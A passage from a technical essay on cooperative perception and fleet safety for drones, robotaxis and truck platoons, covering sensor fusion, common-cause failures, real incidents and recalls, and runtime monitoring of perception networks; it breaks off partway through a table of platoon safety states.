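Vehicles' errors can become linked even when no vehicle relays a message. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which concerns drones that track objects at sea, lists shared starting estimates, overlapping views and common models of motion as other causes. Measuring the distance between two vehicles also links their position errors. According to *Weighted Covariance Intersection for Range-based Distributed Cooperative Localization of Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2025), the link spreads to the vehicles' estimates of speed and orientation, and ignoring it can cause "data incest", in which the estimates become inconsistent or diverge. A car whose satellite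 receiver is two metres off also repeats that error in successive messages, so ten of its messages are not ten independent measurements.

### Covariance intersection and its cost

Covariance intersection is a way to fuse two estimates without knowing how their errors are correlated. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it computes

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

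The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. Ordinary fusion adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ in full, but here their weights sum to one, so the total evidence can't exceed that of the better report. With P₁ = P₂ = 1, P is 1 for any ω. The table compares the methods for the two reports about the van.

| How the two errors are related | True variance of the average | Variance from ordinary fusion | Variance from covariance intersection |
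|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copies of one measurement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, where the reports are independent, covariance intersection gives twice the true variance, so the planner keeps a 3-metre margin where 2.1 metres would do. If the second report had a variance of 4, the method would set ω to 1 and ignore that report, although an independent one would have lowered the variance to 0.8. For a single quantity such as distance along a road, covariance intersection never gives a variance below that of the better report. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022), which applies the method to objects reported by other vehicles, states that the fused covariance is smaller than that of any input, but this example contradicts that.

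In two dimensions, covariance intersection can reduce overall uncertainty. A camera measures direction better than distance, so a car with its camera pointing along the road might locate the van with a variance of 4 square metres along the road and 0.25 across it, while a car in a side street might have the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 0.47 in both directions. The first car's standard deviation falls from 2 metres to 0.69 along the road but rises from 0.5 to 0.69 across it.

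Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlation but not against overconfident senders. Its guarantee holds only if the inputs are consistent, meaning no report understates its variance. A detector whose confidence scores are too high, or a car that leaves out its own position error, breaks this condition before fusion begins.

Machines can sometimes avoid double counting without losing information. Gammelli and colleagues describe a method in which each drone sends only the information that its own measurements have added. Suppose two drones start from a shared estimate with a variance of 1, and each makes an independent measurement with a variance of 1. Each drone's estimate now has a variance of 0.5, which is two units of information, where information is one divided by the variance. If a ground station added the two full estimates, it would get four units, because it would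 count the shared starting estimate twice. If each drone sends only its one new unit, the station can add both to the starting estimate and get the correct total of three. Covariance intersection would give two. But all the machines must agree on the starting estimate, which is easier for a drone team than for cars that meet at a junction for a few seconds.

### Six kinds of error, and collisions in simulation

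In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared what a car detects alone with what it detects when cooperating and found six error patterns.

| Error in the shared picture | The car alone was right | The car alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Cooperation removes an object the car had detected | Cooperation fails to supply an object the car had missed |
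| Misplaced object | Cooperation moves a well-placed object | Cooperation leaves the object in the wrong place |
| Object that isn't there | Cooperation adds a false object | Cooperation keeps the car's own false object |

Only the errors in the middle column leave a car worse off than it would have been alone. In tests on recorded simulator data, most systems made more of the errors in the last column. Performance also depended on the sensors. V2X-ViT, a network that fuses features from vehicles and roadside units, reached an average precision of 0.96 when all the partners had lidar and 0.60 when they had only cameras.

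Guo and colleagues then tested four fusion systems in a simulated car driving through a virtual town. They began with 32 standard routes and kept only those the car could drive without any violation when it had perfect perception, so that any later failures would come from perception. A roadside unit was always nearby to cooperate with the car. In one set of runs, messages arrived 0.5 to 1 second late. In another, the sender's pose was wrong by up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees.

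A car on its own collided on 36.8% of routes. With V2X-ViT the rate was 26.3% under normal communication and 42.1% with delayed messages. The paper's conclusion mentions 32 test routes, but the reported rates don't fit 32. They all fit 19, which is probably how many routes were left after the selection. Converted into routes, the results are:

| System | Normal communication | Delayed messages | Pose error |
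|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 7 of 19 | unaffected | unaffected |
| Early fusion | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Late fusion | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| F-Cooper (intermediate) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| V2X-ViT (intermediate) | 5 | 8 | 5 |

V2X-ViT had two fewer collisions than the car alone under normal communication and one more with delays. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 7 out of 19 is about 16% to 62%.

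The average across the four systems is somewhat more reliable, although they all drove the same routes. They collided on 28% of routes under normal communication and on 36% with either disturbance, compared with 37% for the car alone. The disturbances removed nearly all the benefit of cooperation but didn't clearly make it harmful. The delays were also severe. A car at 50 km/h moves 7 to 14 metres during them, and ENSEMBLE's trucks start to separate after only 150 milliseconds without a message.

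In one simulated crash, late messages kept the car from detecting a vehicle crossing an intersection, so it didn't slow down. In another, a pose error shifted the car's estimate of a hidden pedestrian's position, which was correct under normal communication.

Guo and colleagues also tested which kinds of error were associated with violations such as collisions or leaving the road. Under normal communication, only one of the six kinds, misplaced objects that cooperation failed to correct, had a statistically significant association (p = 0.047). With six tests, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck. The result for pose error is more convincing. Each extra object that cooperation moved out of place raised the odds of a violation by about 17% (p = 0.014).

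### More shared data and more ghosts

Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, ran more than 1,000 simulations of a four-lane motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, varying the proportion of connected cars from 0% to 100%. Each connected car sent its object list ten times a second, and the receiver merged the lists with its own by covariance intersection.

With accurate sensors and positions, the receiver detected over 88% of vehicles up to 300 metres away when 30% of cars were connected, and over 97% when half were. With noisy sensors, the average detection rate never rose above about 80%. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of about 5 metres for an object 100 metres away.

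The detection rate is also based on a loose criterion. A vehicle counted as detected if its estimated position was within 5 metres of its true position. That is more than the width of a motorway lane, so a car in the next lane could appear directly ahead and still count as detected.

Sharing also produced ghost objects, which Mohammadisarab and colleagues define as detections that match no real vehicle or lie more than 5 metres from their match. Ghosts appeared even in the most accurate setting, mostly within the range of the receiver's own sensors. They became more common when the standard deviation of senders' satellite positioning errors rose from 0.5 to 2 metres, and were most common when sensors were also noisy and many cars were connected. Position errors barely affected the detection rate, so an engineer who checked only that figure would have missed the increase in ghosts.

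Many ghosts come from the matching step before fusion. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and a sender reports both of them two metres too far to the left. The receiver's software may match the report of the right-hand car to its own track of the left-hand car. The report of the left-hand car then matches no track, so the software adds a third car that doesn't exist. It can't merge the two reports, because the matching rules treat two objects from one sender as different objects. Covariance intersection doesn't help, since it assumes that the pairing is already correct.

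Within 50 metres of the receiver, position estimates were less accurate when more cars shared data, even for correctly matched vehicles. This may be because the senders' variances didn't fully account for errors in their own positions, so the receiver gave poor reports too much weight. Mohammadisarab and colleagues didn't simulate how the cars would react to ghosts, but ENSEMBLE's analysis of needless braking suggests the reaction could be dangerous.

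### Allowing for position error and delay

A receiver can add the sender's own errors to the variance of each reported object. Suppose a sender's sensors place an object 50 metres away to within 0.1 metres, its satellite position has an error of 0.5 metres, and its heading has an error of 0.6 degrees, all as standard deviations. If these errors are independent, the variance across the sender's line of sight is

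0.1² + 0.5² + 0.52² ≈ 0.53

This gives a standard deviation of 0.73 metres, seven times the figure for the sender's sensor alone. *CONSORT* (2026), a planning method for teams of robots without satellite positioning, similarly adds communication noise to the sender's covariance before fusion and gives less weight to senders that are farther away. Where a pose error is constant, such as when a sender is always half a metre off, Gammelli and colleagues suggest having the software estimate the error along with the other unknowns.

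The receiver can correct for delay by moving the object forward by its speed multiplied by the message's age, which it calculates from the timestamp. After half a second, a car driving at 50 km/h is about 7 metres from its reported position. If it began to brake at 5 m/s² just after the measurement, the corrected position is wrong by only 0.6 metres. After one second the error is 2.5 metres, so this correction works much better for short delays. Gammelli and colleagues also describe keeping a short history of estimates, so that software can insert a late measurement at the time it was taken and recalculate the estimates that follow.

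### Checking and discounting senders

If two cars can see the same object, the receiver can check whether their reports agree. A common test divides the squared distance between the two positions by the sum of their variances:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The software compares two position reports by dividing the squared distance between them by the sum of their variances. If both reports describe the same object and their errors are independent, the result in two dimensions is below 9.21 in 99% of cases. Two reports 5 metres apart, each with a variance of 1 square metre in each direction, give 12.5, so the software doesn't merge them. If the sender had stated a variance of 4, the result would be 5 and the software would accept the report, but ordinary fusion would give it only a fifth of the weight.

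The test also rejects 1% of correct pairs. A car that received 200 reports a second would reject about two each second, and if its software turned each rejected report into a new object, it would create ghosts. Trackers usually accept a new object only after it has appeared several times, such as in three of the last five messages. At ten messages a second, this takes at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 7 metres. Waiting removes brief ghosts but not those caused by a lasting position error.

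A more serious limit is that the check needs two views of the same object, but cooperation is most valuable when only one car can see it. If a single car reports a pedestrian behind a van, the receiver has nothing to compare the report with. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the senders run identical software, because they may make the same mistakes.

A receiver can estimate a sender's reliability from its past reports on objects that both can see. Gammelli and colleagues describe increasing a sensor's assumed variance when its readings repeatedly disagree with predictions, and keeping a health score for each source. The same methods can reduce the weight given to a faulty car's reports, but they work less well against an attacker, who could send accurate reports until choosing to cause harm. An attacker could also attach a tiny variance to a false position, which would give that report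 most of the weight. The receiver can limit this by rejecting any variance smaller than is plausible given the sender's position error and the radio link.

These checks suit object lists better than learned features, which engineers can't easily inspect. According to *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), corrupted features from one machine can make the shared picture worse than the one each machine would have alone, and benchmarks rarely measure this.

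### Sending only what reduces uncertainty

Larger teams send more repeated observations (*Active Visual Perception*, 2025), so choosing what to send can save radio capacity and reduce double counting. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which cars exchange short text messages, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text, chooses manoeuvres.

Every car first broadcasts its position and velocity. A car that wants to merge then requests detections only from cars within 50 metres that are heading towards the place it wants to reach. Each detection comes with a confidence that the sender has calibrated by conformal prediction. If both cars see an object, the receiver adopts the higher confidence and measures the gain as

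gain = log(p_both / p_own)

p_own is the receiver's own confidence, and p_both is the higher of the receiver's and the sender's confidence. In the tests, sharing raised average confidence from 0.25 to 0.71, a gain of ln(0.71/0.25) ≈ 1.04. Taking the higher value also avoids one kind of double counting, because two copies of a report with a confidence of 0.8 still give 0.8.

The tests covered four simulated scenarios with merges, junctions and hidden vehicles. The driving score combines progress with compliance with traffic rules.

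| Method | Driving score | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 48.9% | none |
| Share everything, without fusion | 52.4% | 89 KB |
| Share everything, with fusion | 78.8% | 89 KB |
| Share selected messages, with fusion (UNCAP) | 80.3% | 33 KB |
| Share images as well as text | 69.5% | 33,600 KB |

UNCAP scored 31 percentage points higher than a car without communication. Most of that gain came from the fusion step. Selection added 1.5 points but cut the data by 63%. In an appendix, the average score over nine scenarios is 84%. Bhatt and colleagues did not test UNCAP with lost messages or on real cars. Each decision took about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 33 metres.

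The method has two weaknesses in how it values messages. Bhatt and colleagues state that joint perception is never worse than the best observer's, but the method uses the most confident car's prediction, and that car isn't always the most accurate. If a helper is 95% sure that a motorcycle is a road sign, a less confident receiver adopts the error. The calculated gain also can't be negative, because the higher of the two confidences is never below the receiver's own, so it can't identify a misleading report.

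The system's second filter excludes messages that lower the car's confidence in its plan. Taken literally, this rule could exclude the most important message. For example, if a car is 80% confident that it should merge and a neighbour reports a fast vehicle in the next lane, the car's confidence should fall. A safer filter would rank messages by how much they could change the plan, whether they raise or lower confidence.

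### When a car does better alone

Cooperation helps most with objects the receiver sees poorly or not at all. For a pedestrian behind a van, a report with a standard deviation of 0.73 metres is far better than no report. If the same report describes a car 20 metres ahead that the receiver's own sensors place to within 0.1 metres, fusion lowers the variance only from 0.01 to 0.0098, even if the errors are independent. The report can then help little, while a matching error could shift the car's estimated position or create a false duplicate beside it. This is consistent with Mohammadisarab and colleagues' finding that nearby vehicles were placed less accurately as more cars shared data.

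Encoding, sending and fusing data can also take longer than a car has to decide, as in the example of emergency braking on a motorway in *General Collaborative Intelligence*. A car that can see the brake lights ahead should brake without waiting for a message. The same survey warns that researchers mostly publish cases where cooperation works, so the published results probably make cooperation look more dependable than it is.

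Engineers can limit the harm with a simple rule that shared data may add objects to a car's own list but may not remove any. Shared data then can't hide a pedestrian that the car has already detected. But other cars also can't correct the car's own false detections, and the rule doesn't prevent ghosts. It is easy to apply in late fusion, where the car has its own list before any messages arrive. With intermediate fusion, the car would have to run a second detector on its own data to produce that list, which takes computing power that it may need for other tasks.

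## When do several machines fail together?

A second car's detections help only when that car notices something the first one missed. Suppose two cars approach the same crossing, and each overlooks a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one car doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, the chance that both overlook the same pedestrian is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

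or one in a million. The multiplication is tempting because it makes a strong safety claim cheap. By the 3/n rule, each car would need only about 3,000 error-free encounters, whereas supporting one in a million directly would take about three million.

Common-cause failures, in which several machines fail for one shared reason, ruin this calculation. Reliability engineers, first in the nuclear industry, have allowed for them with the beta-factor model. In this model, a share β of each machine's failures comes from causes that hit both machines at once, and the other failures occur separately. If each machine fails with probability q, then

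P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The two cars both miss the pedestrian about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two cars both miss | Three cars all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
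| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third car would make a joint miss a thousand times rarer if the cars failed independently, but with a β of 0.1 it makes almost no difference. The model slightly understates the benefit of the third car because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every machine. More detailed versions use separate shares for causes that affect two machines and causes that affect three.

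### Why machines in a fleet are not independent

Two cars with the same trained network will usually make the same error on the same image. In traffic, they see a pedestrian from different places, so their images differ. How much this helps depends on why the first car failed. If a parked van blocked its view, a car across the junction may see the pedestrian easily. If the network never learned what an overturned trailer looks like, a view from another angle probably won't help. If both cars use a map that lacks a new lane closure, their viewpoints don't matter.

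Engineers can estimate β by testing both cars on the same encounters and finding the fraction of the first car's misses that the second car also makes. If the first car misses 200 pedestrians and the second misses 60 of those, β is about 0.3. The estimate holds only for the mix of conditions in the test.

Different software doesn't guarantee independence either. Suppose two manufacturers' cars share no code, and each misses a tenth of pedestrians in dense fog and none in other weather. If one encounter in 100 takes place in fog, each car's overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both cars miss in

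0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of encounters, or 1 in 10,000, as if β were 0.1. A radar, which fog barely affects, would reduce this figure far more than a third manufacturer's camera network.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. NTSB Reports, an independent website, reproduces the agency's records of the two drones as *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*.

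| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise a mobile crane about 2 km north-east of the drone base |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data end at a height of about 61 metres, some 46 metres west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 49 metres east of the crane |

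Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so one that went up after the morning scan could stay unknown to every drone for hours. All the morning's flights relied on the same scan, so the second flight was not an independent trial.

According to the records, neither drone avoided a stationary crane in calm, clear daylight. The records don't include what the drones' cameras detected, so the drones may have missed the boom, detected it too late, or detected it and failed to steer away. The second drone descended from about 61 to 18 metres in its last four seconds of contact. It was more likely falling after the impact than trying to avoid the boom, because it was flying east and its last contact was east of the crane. The crane's operator estimated that the drones struck at 46 to 50 metres, which conflicts with the first drone's much higher last recorded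 height. Both records are factual reports and give no probable cause.

An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the company was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Amazon added visual inspections for cranes and resumed flights two days after the crashes. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) points out that Amazon designed the MK30 to detect and avoid obstacles by itself. The late crane suggests a planning failure, but that can't explain why this protection didn't work.

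A pilots' association has argued that two strikes on one obstacle indicate a "systemic problem", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. This seems right about the scan the drones shared. The strikes are weaker evidence of a systemic problem in perception, because two drones of the same model approaching the same boom on the same route test their software little more than one drone would.

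The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended. If Amazon had held departures on that route after losing an aircraft without explanation, the shared cause would have destroyed one drone instead of two. The record doesn't show what Amazon's staff knew during those seven minutes.

### Two drones that shut down in the air

Amazon lost two MK30 drones four minutes apart on 16 December 2024, at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to its six propellers at 66 metres while returning to land, and the second did the same at 56 metres, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Faulty height readings from lidar had caused both drones' software to register a landing. The NTSB's probable cause is an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", in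 RecallCheck's copy of its record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Claims Journal reports that the drones were flying in light rain and that the NTSB found the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both accounts attribute the failures to the update, which the two drones shared by design. If it was raining, the rain would have been a second shared cause.

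The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs that pressed in when the drone touched the ground. According to people familiar with the design, its software accepted that the drone had landed only if two of the three sensors agreed. In the air, neither prong would be pressed in, so a false lidar reading alone would not be enough. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. A company spokesperson called the story misleading and said Amazon had found ways to replicate the prongs' function and now used several sensor inputs, but declined to describe them. Those details matter because if one program interprets all the sensors, a bad update could corrupt every reading at once.

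The failure happened on a test range, where a shared fault does the least harm. The FAA approved the corrected software on 12 March 2025, 86 days after the crashes. Amazon paused customer deliveries in January, though it said the crashes were not the main reason, and resumed them in April.

### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turn lane. It was towing a pickup that faced backwards, at an angle that made it stick out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi in that lane ran into the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and neither car had a passenger, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) and *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

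Waymo traced the collisions to its software, which wrongly predicted the path of the pickup because the pickup was pointing in one direction and moving in another. Sharing detections between the cars would probably not have helped, because the second car's software would have made the same prediction even if the first car had sent it a perfect report of the pickup's position.

Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare" in its filing. That may be true for a car picked at random, but other Waymo cars nearby were more likely to meet it because the tow truck was still on the same streets. Suppose a car meets such a combination once in a million hours. If encounters were independent, the chance that another of the 444 recalled vehicles would meet one within ten minutes of the first encounter would be about 1 in 13,500. The second encounter actually came several minutes after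 the first. Waymo filed the recall in February 2024, after correcting the software in all 444 vehicles.

### Failures that spread

In Tolleson, Pendleton and Phoenix, the machines appear to have failed separately for the same reason. In a team that exchanges messages or drives in close formation, one machine's failure can also cause another machine to fail.

A platoon is string stable if a change of speed at the front doesn't grow as it passes back along the convoy. Suppose the front truck's speed rises and falls slightly at a frequency ω, and let G(ω) be the size of the follower's speed change divided by that of the truck ahead. The condition is

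G(ω) ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

Whether a platoon meets it depends on the controller. A simple one sets each truck's acceleration to

k₁ × (gap − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of truck ahead − own speed)

where h is the intended time gap in seconds, and k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the truck reacts to errors in distance and speed. For ideal trucks that carry out commands instantly, the condition on G(ω) then becomes

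k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.7, the time gap must be at least 1.22 seconds. The table applies these values to three gaps from the ENSEMBLE project.

| Time gap | k₁h² + 2k₂h | Largest growth per truck | Disturbance at the ninth follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 s (driver-support function) | 2.35 | None | No larger than at the front |
| 0.8 s (first design) | 1.25 | 4% | Up to 1.4 times as large |
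| 0.3 s (autonomous function) | 0.44 | 15% | Up to 3.4 times as large |

A controller that tries to keep a fixed distance at every speed has an h of zero, so it can never meet the condition. Real trucks need longer gaps than this calculation gives, because their engines and brakes respond with a lag.

Radio messages can remove the problem. If each truck receives the acceleration of the truck ahead without delay, an ideal controller can reduce the ratio to 1/√(1 + h²ω²), which is never above 1, even at 0.3 seconds. But the whole platoon then depends on one channel, and if interference blocks it, every follower loses this protection at once. This is why ENSEMBLE's trucks start to separate when messages stop.

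An error can do harm even if it doesn't grow. Suppose one drone in a search team has a fogged lens and marks its strips of ground as searched. The other drones read the shared map and stay away, so no drone with a clear lens searches those strips. The team could guard against this by searching some strips twice. If it rechecked one strip in ten at random, there would still be a 12% chance that it rechecked none of the fogged drone's 20 strips. Rechecking the strips with the poorest images would work better, provided each drone records image quality when it marks a strip. Cars that relay one another's reports can also mistake copies of one report for independent confirmation.

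The remedy depends on why the machines fail together. Different sensors or software help against a shared cause, but they won't stop a drone from acting on a wrong mark that another machine put on a map. To prevent that, designers have to limit how much one machine's data or commands can affect the others.

### One fix for every machine

Identical machines also have an advantage, because a company can correct its software once and send the correction to the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who misjudges a towed pickup learns something that other drivers don't. Three more of Waymo's recall filings help show how quickly that happens: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses; *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads; and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway work zones.

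| Fault | Vehicles | First reported event | Software fix on all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast for a towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 32 days later |
| Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 56 days later |
| Entering freeway work zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 79 days later |
| Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |

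These times are short for correcting hundreds or thousands of vehicles, but very long compared with the few minutes between the two collisions with the pickup. Waymo can restrict where its cars drive much faster than it can repair their software. After the flooding incident, it barred its whole fleet that same day from places and conditions with a high risk of flooding on high-speed roads. In Tolleson, even a same-day restriction would have been too late, because only a decision within seven minutes could have saved the second drone.

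Software updates that fix faults across a fleet can also introduce them. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes wrongly concluded that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

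Companies can limit this danger by updating a few vehicles first, but a small trial reveals only common faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 vehicle-hours and each car drives 15 hours a day. The fault would take about 22 days to appear in a trial group of 30 cars, but it would appear four or five times a day in a fleet of 3,000. The school-bus fault fits this pattern. Waymo began the release on 20 August and deployed it broadly in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September.

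A fix may also fail even when it reaches every vehicle. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that five violations occurred after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November 2025 that updates were in place. Some of those cars may have been running the old software, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, federal regulators have since opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo announced the remedy.

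The record on work zones is worse. After several of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US. The circumstances varied, so the incidents may not all have the same cause, but neither the operational measures nor the software update prevented more of them.

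Amazon's drones may have a similar difficulty with cables. One clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that another hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit a year later. Regulators have only begun to investigate the second crash, so it is too early to say whether the two share a cause.

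Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That could be true even if their failures come in clusters, because an average crash rate doesn't show whether crashes happen together. Clustered failures matter more as fleets grow. The November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, about ten times as many as the towed-pickup recall. If a fault had the same rate per vehicle-hour and Waymo again took 32 days to correct it, it would now occur about ten times as often before the fix.

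## How is risk watched while the machines are operating?

A software fix can take weeks to reach a whole fleet, but a truck that drives into a fog bank has only a few seconds to respond. To respond in time, it needs a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a component or the whole system is still within safe limits.

A monitor can check the input, the situation or the conditions for cooperation. In a platoon, an input monitor checks whether the camera images resemble those in the detector's training data. A situation monitor estimates the current danger, which rises if, for example, a car in the next lane seems about to cut in. A cooperation monitor checks whether the conditions under which engineers approved the short gap between trucks still hold, such as good brakes on every truck and messages that arrive on time. A platoon needs all three, because the images can differ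 from the training data on an empty road, where little can go wrong, and resemble it when a car cuts in.

### Is the input unfamiliar?

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, object that some researchers equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A car can handle a strange scene correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The hardest inputs to detect look almost like the training data but mean something different.

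Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such monitors find errors. Their network locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen in training. It made an error on 20.2% of them. They then added three monitors:

- A conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the approach path in the specification.
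- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects images with extreme values.
- An internal monitor compares values inside the network with those it produced for correct detections in training.

The table converts their results into shares that are easier to compare.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
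|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught 48% of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images. That is little better than rejecting 41% at random, which would catch about 41% of the errors. The rejected images included correct detections, which made up about 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use. The comparison is a little unfair to the conditions monitor, which is meant to keep the network out of situations that nobody has specified, even when its detections there are correct. The image monitor was also deliberately simple.

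The difference between an unfamiliar image and a wrong answer was clearest when the images were degraded. In heavy simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the image monitor rejected 95%. In the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, but the internal monitor caught only 6% of those errors, probably because the noise also distorts the internal values the monitor uses. This is a good reason to check the image before the network's internals.

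### SafeML's distance and p-value

SafeML, first published in 2020, measures how far new data have drifted from the training data. According to *Keep your Distance* (2022), the software collects new inputs in a buffer and compares the batch with trusted data stored during training. A larger batch can reveal smaller drifts but takes longer to fill. At 30 frames a second, a batch of 300 frames takes ten seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels about 220 metres.

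The comparison uses cumulative distributions. For pixel values, F(x) is the share of pixels with a value of x or less. One of SafeML's measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_new(x) − F_train(x)| dx

Suppose the training images have red values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a dark new image has 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Paired in order, the values differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so W is the average of these differences, 0.25.

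A distance means little by itself, because even familiar images differ somewhat from the average. SafeML therefore draws B random samples from the training data and counts how many lie at least as far away as the new input:

p = (number of samples with a distance of at least W) / B

If 4 of 1,000 samples are that far away, p is 0.004. A small p-value means the new input would be unusual among the training data, but p is not the probability that the network is wrong.

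Someone still has to choose the threshold. *Q-SafeML* (2025) lists this choice among the method's remaining difficulties, although researchers have proposed automatic tuning. The paper also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

A distance based only on pixel values does not depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling a stop sign's pixels until the sign is unrecognizable would not change the distance. Later versions compare values from inside the neural network, which should help with this problem but has the same weakness as the internal runway monitor.

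### A platoon that misreads a speed sign

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues connected SafeML to a risk model for a simulated platoon. A person drives the lead vehicle, and the followers adjust their speed to the traffic signs they recognise. The sign classifier is a neural network trained on a public set of more than 50,000 German sign images in 43 classes. For each image, SafeML compares the red, green and blue values with those in training images of the sign that the classifier reported, because the true sign isn't known during operation.

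The result goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes (its "parents"). The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the table entries:

Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Π Pr(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

Once the software has entered the values it has observed, it can calculate the probabilities of the remaining variables. Suppose a flagged image means there is a 0.3 chance that the vehicle's speed is acceptable. If the vehicle is safe with probability 0.9 when its speed is acceptable and 0.2 when it isn't, the overall probability that it is safe is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

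The platoon's network combines SafeML's flag with the speed limit from the sign, the vehicle's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance sensors. It outputs a probability for each of six states.

| State | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| S0, fully safe | All conditions hold | Drive normally |
| S1, safe with uncertainty | One element is uncertain | Continue and monitor |
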